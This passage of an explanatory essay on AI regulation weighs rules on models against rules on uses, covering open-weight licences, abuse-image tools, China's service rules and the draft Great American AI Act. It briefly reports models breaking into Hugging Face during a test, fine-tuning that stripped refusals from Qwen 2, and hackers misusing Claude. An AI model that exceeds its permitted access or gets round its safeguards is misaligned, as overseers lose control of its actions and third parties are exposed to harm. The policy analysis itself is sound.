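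Normally, only the licensor can enforce these terms. A woman whose photograph somebody has altered is not a party to the licence, so she would have to rely on other laws. The licensor's claim is also uncertain. A copyright claim works only if copyright protects the weights, and courts have not settled whether it covers numbers that a computer adjusted automatically. A contract claim works only against people who accepted the terms, which might exclude someone who got the files from a friend. A developer that gave its model away may also struggle to show that it lost money.

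No developer appears to have won a court case against someone for using open weights in a way their licence forbids. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models despite Meta's ban on military use. Licences probably have more influence on companies, whose lawyers read them, and on download sites, which can cite a breach as a reason to remove a file.

Removing a model from a hosting site may not make it unavailable. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most popular open-weight image models, from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Other users had kept the files and put them back online.

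### Prosecutions, takedowns and availability

No one can be convicted under the British offence on child abuse models until it is in force, but courts have already punished people for the images. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images and selling them. He had used a commercial 3D design program with AI features. The program remained legal, and even under the new offence prosecutors could not have treated it as an abuse tool, because its makers sold it to artists.

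Civil cases have closed some nudification services. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Many services were still operating, however. The following month the publication Indicator counted 85 such sites, with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The two counts use different measures, so comparing them would not show whether the total rose or fell.

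Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of particular real people, almost all of them women. People had downloaded these files almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made the files harder to find without any new law.

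Figures on AI-made child abuse material show that the problem is growing, but they don't show how many people have a specialised model, because they count images, videos and web pages. The Home Office factsheet says that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% from a base that works out at only 13 videos in 2024. Reports of AI-made abuse material more than doubled in a year, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a release from DSIT, the UK's technology department. Each report refers to one web page, which may contain a single image or many.

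Laws against tools made for abuse are most likely to affect people who sell, advertise or host them. Sellers have to attract customers and take payment, and both leave evidence of what the tool is for. Many buyers could not adapt a model themselves, so shutting down sellers should reduce abuse even though general models remain available. Someone who adapts a general model for private use is much harder to catch.

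The approach would also be difficult to extend to hacking or biological weapons. A ban on possessing a model made for child abuse images deprives the public of almost nothing, because such a model has no legitimate use outside authorised testing and investigation. But a model fine-tuned to break into computers may be what a security company needs, and its maker can honestly describe it as a tool for testing defences. A criminal may not even need a specialised model. The strongest general models are already good at hacking, and a court could not find that they were made for crime.

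## Proposals to regulate uses and hosted services instead of models

A court can find that somebody adapted a model to make child abuse images, but a general model has no single purpose to find. Many engineers, investors and scholars conclude that the law should leave models alone and govern what people do with them. They have three different things in mind, often in the same article:

- rules for particular uses, such as lending or medical diagnosis
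- general laws against fraud, discrimination, hacking and so on, whatever tool the offender used
- duties on companies that run AI services for the public

Some existing laws already regulate how AI is used. HIPAA, the US health privacy law from 1996, has shaped how AI tools handle patients' data, according to Tech Policy Press. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission banned the sale of fake reviews, and the ban applies whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

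### Releasing a model and deploying it

SB 1047 used the words "release" and "deploy" without defining them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) defines releasing a model as giving its weights and code to somebody else, free or for money, and deploying it as running a system, such as ChatGPT, that uses the model. Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models, wants the law to regulate only deployment.

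Howard prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B and observes that they do nothing by themselves. Running the model only turns one list of numbers into another. Harm becomes possible when somebody connects the output to the world, so he would regulate that connection. An inspector can also examine more in a deployed system, including filters, human oversight and a procedure for appeals. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, quotes Howard's advice to concentrate on high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

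The law can forbid people to publish a file that does nothing by itself, such as a list of stolen bank passwords. That model weights are only numbers, which also do nothing by themselves, is therefore a weak argument against regulating their release. The case for regulation depends on how easily someone could use the file to cause harm, and whether anyone could stop them before they do.

Howard's better practical argument is that a developer can install safeguards in a system but not in a model. This fairly described trained refusals in 2024, but the filtering experiments that O'Brien and colleagues published a year later weaken the argument, at least for scientific knowledge.

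Howard would regulate internal deployment as well as public services. Such a law would have applied to OpenAI when its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, whereas the EU AI Act may not cover that case because of its exclusion for research. But he concedes that other people can remove the safeguards from an open-source system, and that regulation of this kind can only define what is legal and "can't actually control what people do".

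### Motors, emails and hammers

In the dispute over SB 1047, Andrew Ng compared a model to a motor, which can end up in a blender or a bomb. *How should AI be regulated?*, a blog post that also mentions Ng's stakes in several AI start-ups, quotes him as saying that safety is "a property of the application". Regulators inspect dialysis machines much more strictly than blenders, though both contain motors. A single safety rule for all motors would therefore be too strict for blenders or too lax for dialysis machines.

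Ng's comparison of AI models to motors leaves out the bomb's other parts. Governments let anyone buy a motor but restrict explosives, which also have peaceful uses, because explosives contribute far more to the harm. A model that sorts job applications is like the motor, while one that can break into a defended network by itself is closer to the explosive. Testing can show which comparison fits a given model, so Ng's argument doesn't remove the need to measure capabilities.

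Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument more carefully in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). When somebody asks a model for a persuasive email, the request can be the same whether they are advertising a sale or trying to steal passwords, because the dangerous part is a link they add later. An email provider can see the link and thousands of similar messages, so it is better placed to block the attack. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, they believe restrictions built into models fail to stop serious offenders and hinder honest users.

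This argument is convincing when a harmful request looks the same as a harmless one. It is less convincing when the wording makes the danger obvious, as in a request for instructions to make a known pathogen spread more easily. AI agents have also weakened the argument since 2024, because an agent that chooses the victim, writes the phishing email and then uses the stolen password has most of the context that a chatbot lacked.

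*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), recommends relying mainly on existing law. Perault argues that the law punishes a murderer whatever the weapon and doesn't dictate how people make hammers. He adds that governments did not burden the protocols behind websites and email, but could still prosecute people who used them for crime. Perault proposes training prosecutors to handle AI cases and helping agencies share information. He warns that rules on development would favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance.

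The firm has invested in many AI companies, including the French open-weight developer Mistral, and would profit if they had fewer legal duties. Its point about start-ups may still be right. But its hammer example is selective, because governments do regulate how companies make many other products, including cars and medicines.

### The IEEE Spectrum proposal

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in early 2026, turns these ideas into a scheme. It starts from the fact that people can copy published weights at almost no cost. Licences for training or publishing models would therefore burden obedient companies, while reckless ones moved abroad or worked in secret. The article would instead match duties to the risk of each use:

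- For everyday chat and drafting, companies would tell people that they are using AI and take basic precautions.
- For decisions about individuals, such as screening applicants for jobs or loans, they would need a written risk assessment, human oversight and a record of the model's origins, tests and safeguards.
- For safety-critical work, such as advising doctors or running a power grid, they would have to test the system for that particular use, monitor it and report incidents.
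- Only licensed facilities with verified operators could use hazardous dual-use functions, such as faking a voice to defeat an identity check. The law would ban tools whose main purpose is illegal.

Regulators would enforce these duties through businesses that AI products depend on, such as app stores, cloud platforms, payment companies, advertising networks and insurers. For risky uses, operators would have to prove their identity and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A company that ignored the rules might lose its hosting or insurance before a regulator opened a case.

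Regulating the companies that a service relies on, such as app stores, advertisers and insurers, should work well against a business, which needs customers and a way to collect their money. Someone who runs a downloaded model for their own purposes doesn't need any of these companies, though they may need to rent a computer if the model is too large for their own.

The treatment of dual-use functions also conflicts with the article's title. To confine voice-faking to licensed facilities, a government would have to restrict the release of models that are good at it. Otherwise, the licence would bind security companies that applied for one while fraudsters downloaded the same capability. So the scheme has to regulate models in the cases where the danger is greatest, or accept that this tier will mostly punish offenders after the event.

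### What China requires of public services

The article also borrows China's practice of imposing duties on companies that offer AI services to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

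Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user and keep records. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 20 lets officials have foreign services blocked if those services don't comply.

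China's rules for generative AI regulate the data that providers use for training (Article 7) as well as the services themselves. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the state, so the rules are not mainly about preventing weapons or cyberattacks. An American law could hardly copy those requirements under the First Amendment, but it could copy the duties to keep records, exclude abusive users and repair faults, which don't depend on the political content.

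A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows how officials can test a service's safeguards rather than its capabilities. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

Howard describes how fine-tuning removed such a safeguard from a released model. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2 72B followed the official Chinese position on sensitive subjects and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Another developer fine-tuned it into a version called Dolphin, in about 0.03% of the original training time. Dolphin described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed, and said that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. The EU's one-third threshold for modifiers is more than 1,000 times as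 high as 0.03%, although it is based on computation rather than time.

Chinese regulators can keep forbidden answers off Chinese services, but their rules do not control what a model can do once someone abroad downloads and retrains it. China's experience still offers supporters of use rules some encouragement, because its companies have published the strongest open-weight models while operating under strict service rules.

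### A lender and an attacker

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, and rejects too many qualified applicants from one ethnic group as a result. The applicants know which bank rejected them. In the United States, the bank must tell them its specific reasons, even if it says the model is too complicated to explain. After several complaints, a state attorney general demands the records.

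The records cover 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with similar incomes and debts. The bank approved 60% of one group and 42% of the other, or 51% overall. To check whether luck could explain the gap, the investigators divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

(0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × 2/1000) ≈ 8.

A result above 2 is already unusual, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a result of 8. The investigators can also submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or neighbourhood. If the bank has broken the law, they can fine it and order it to stop. They can do all of this whether the model was hosted or downloaded, and regardless of who modified it.

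In a similar real case, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. One claim was that the company had failed to test its automated lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it at home to break into a hospital's network, routing the attack through hacked computers in several countries. The hospital notices three weeks later, when its files no longer open. Its logs show some of the commands and the address of the last computer in the chain, but not which model the attacker used. No AI company has a record of the requests. Hacking is already a crime, so a new rule on use would add nothing to what prosecutors can charge. Police may still catch the attacker through a payment or a boast,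 but only after the hospital has lost its files.

The difference affects deterrence too. A person who weighs only costs and benefits will break the law unless

penalty > gain / probability of punishment.

If a bank expects to gain $2 million from breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of being punished, a fine above $4 million is enough to deter it, and a bank can pay that much. If an attacker expects to gain $500,000 and has a 2% chance of being punished, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million. Few individuals could pay that, so the state would have to rely on prison and better detective work.

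The provider of a hosted model may notice when someone uses it for an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A few of the attacks had already succeeded, but monitoring gave investigators a starting point that they would not have had if the hackers had run a private copy of a model. A legal duty to monitor hosted services would make such detection more common, but it might also push careful attackers towards open-weight models.

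Rules on use therefore suit harms that an identifiable organisation repeatedly causes to people who can complain. Such harms occur in lending, hiring, insurance and medical advice, and money can repair much of the damage. Fraud is harder to control this way, although banks and payment companies can block some of it without knowing who the fraudster is. Rules on use work least well against a rare attack by someone who is hard to trace, especially if it could kill many people.

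### When punishment comes too late

Prison may not deter someone willing to start a pandemic, and no court can compensate the people it kills. Supporters of limits on models also doubt that legislators can foresee the uses they would have to regulate. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris, who advises governments on AI risks, told Canada's Parliament that nobody can count the applications of a general model. He compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of whac-a-mole. He thinks some of the most extreme risks come from the model itself.

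An article in Fortune (2026) starts from the same difficulty but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that regulators should keep evaluating systems in actual use because nobody can test a model before release for every task, tool and setting. Both conclusions are too broad. General laws on conduct don't need a list of uses, since hacking is illegal whatever the application. A test for a few catastrophic capabilities doesn't need one either, because evaluators are looking for particular skills. Continuous evaluation also requires someone who can observe the system, which is feasible when a host or a hospital runs it but not when someone runs a private copy.

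Carnegie Endowment (2025), a paper from a foreign policy think tank, argues that rules on models and rules on uses are both likely to miss many of the most serious risks. It recommends regulating large developers as companies, much as US law regulates banks and insurers. Such regulation could cover secret projects and risky internal use, which a rule about products might overlook. However, a company's duties would not apply to people outside it who have its published weights.

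Critics object that rules on use come too late because they apply only after someone has done harm. Supporters reply, with some force, that once any sufficiently capable model is available for download, a ban on releasing others will not stop someone who wants to attack a hospital, because the attacker can use the available one.

Rules on use also fail against the determined attackers who get around release rules, but the two approaches can help at different times. A release rule can protect people until the first model with the capability it targets becomes public. After that, it loses most of its value against determined attackers. Criminal law seldom stops a first attack by someone who expects to escape, but it still applies years after the weights have spread. A legislature can adopt both, and the eventual failure of one is a poor reason to give up the other.

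Legislatures can also act before harm occurs without regulating the model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, not just AI systems. For a biological attack, that chain may include a company that makes DNA to order. A law can require the company to check who each customer is and what they are ordering. This check works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. For hacking, a law can require hospitals to keep offline backups and software suppliers to fix known flaws quickly.

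The strongest case for not regulating capabilities is that a government can instead place duties on organisations it can find, and these duties protect people from copies of models that it cannot recall. But this protection depends on organisations keeping their defences up to date. A DNA company can screen orders only for sequences it knows to be dangerous, and some hospitals will always be late installing software updates. Where defences are weak and the possible harm is very large, there is still a case for delaying a model's release.

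### The Great American AI Act

The distinction between development and use also affects which government may act. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. The Senate rejected a much broader proposal, a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

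The draft's definition of development, quoted in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model meets safety or capability thresholds. A state therefore could not set its own capability limit for the training stage. The table applies the draft to six kinds of state law.

| A state law that would … | Probable result | Reason |
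|---|---|---|
| make lenders explain refusals by AI | Survives | It regulates a use |
| let injured people sue over a defective model | Survives | The draft preserves product liability claims |
| make developers filter hazardous biology out of training data | Blocked | It regulates training |
| ban developing AI with the intention of producing child abuse images | Blocked, in Bullock's view | It regulates development, although general laws against the images survive |
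| make chatbots safer for children | Uncertain | Companies may be able to comply only by retraining the model |
| ban publishing the weights of models with dangerous hacking skills | Uncertain | The decision to publish comes before deployment, but publication may count as deployment |

The fourth example, from a Texas law, resembles the British offence of making or adapting an abuse tool. The resemblance suggests that rules on uses can be awkward to separate from rules on models. Texas could punish someone for possessing abuse images but perhaps not a developer for building the model that makes them.

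Courts may also look beyond a law's wording to its effect. Bullock cites a case in which the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain pork in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a court might treat a rule about chatbots as a rule on development if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

A ban on publishing weights is harder to classify. A developer could obey it by offering the model as a hosted service, without retraining it, so a state could argue that the ban regulates distribution. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would preserve state laws on distributing AI systems and products that incorporate models, but weights alone may be neither. A legislature that used Howard's separate word for release could say plainly whether states may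 regulate publication.

The draft would regulate development, which Howard and a16z would leave unregulated. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and hire licensed auditors to check them. The draft would move rules on development to the federal government and leave most rules on use with the states. Bullock calls this the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the draft would stop them from responding to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

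The sponsors restricted states differently in the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. According to the summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026), the act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Because the restriction depends on the kind of risk, a state could presumably still make developers summarise their training data, which the June draft would have blocked. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the restriction has no end date. It would also start at once, although the system of private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to build.

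FRONTIER would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The House sent the bill to two committees in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.
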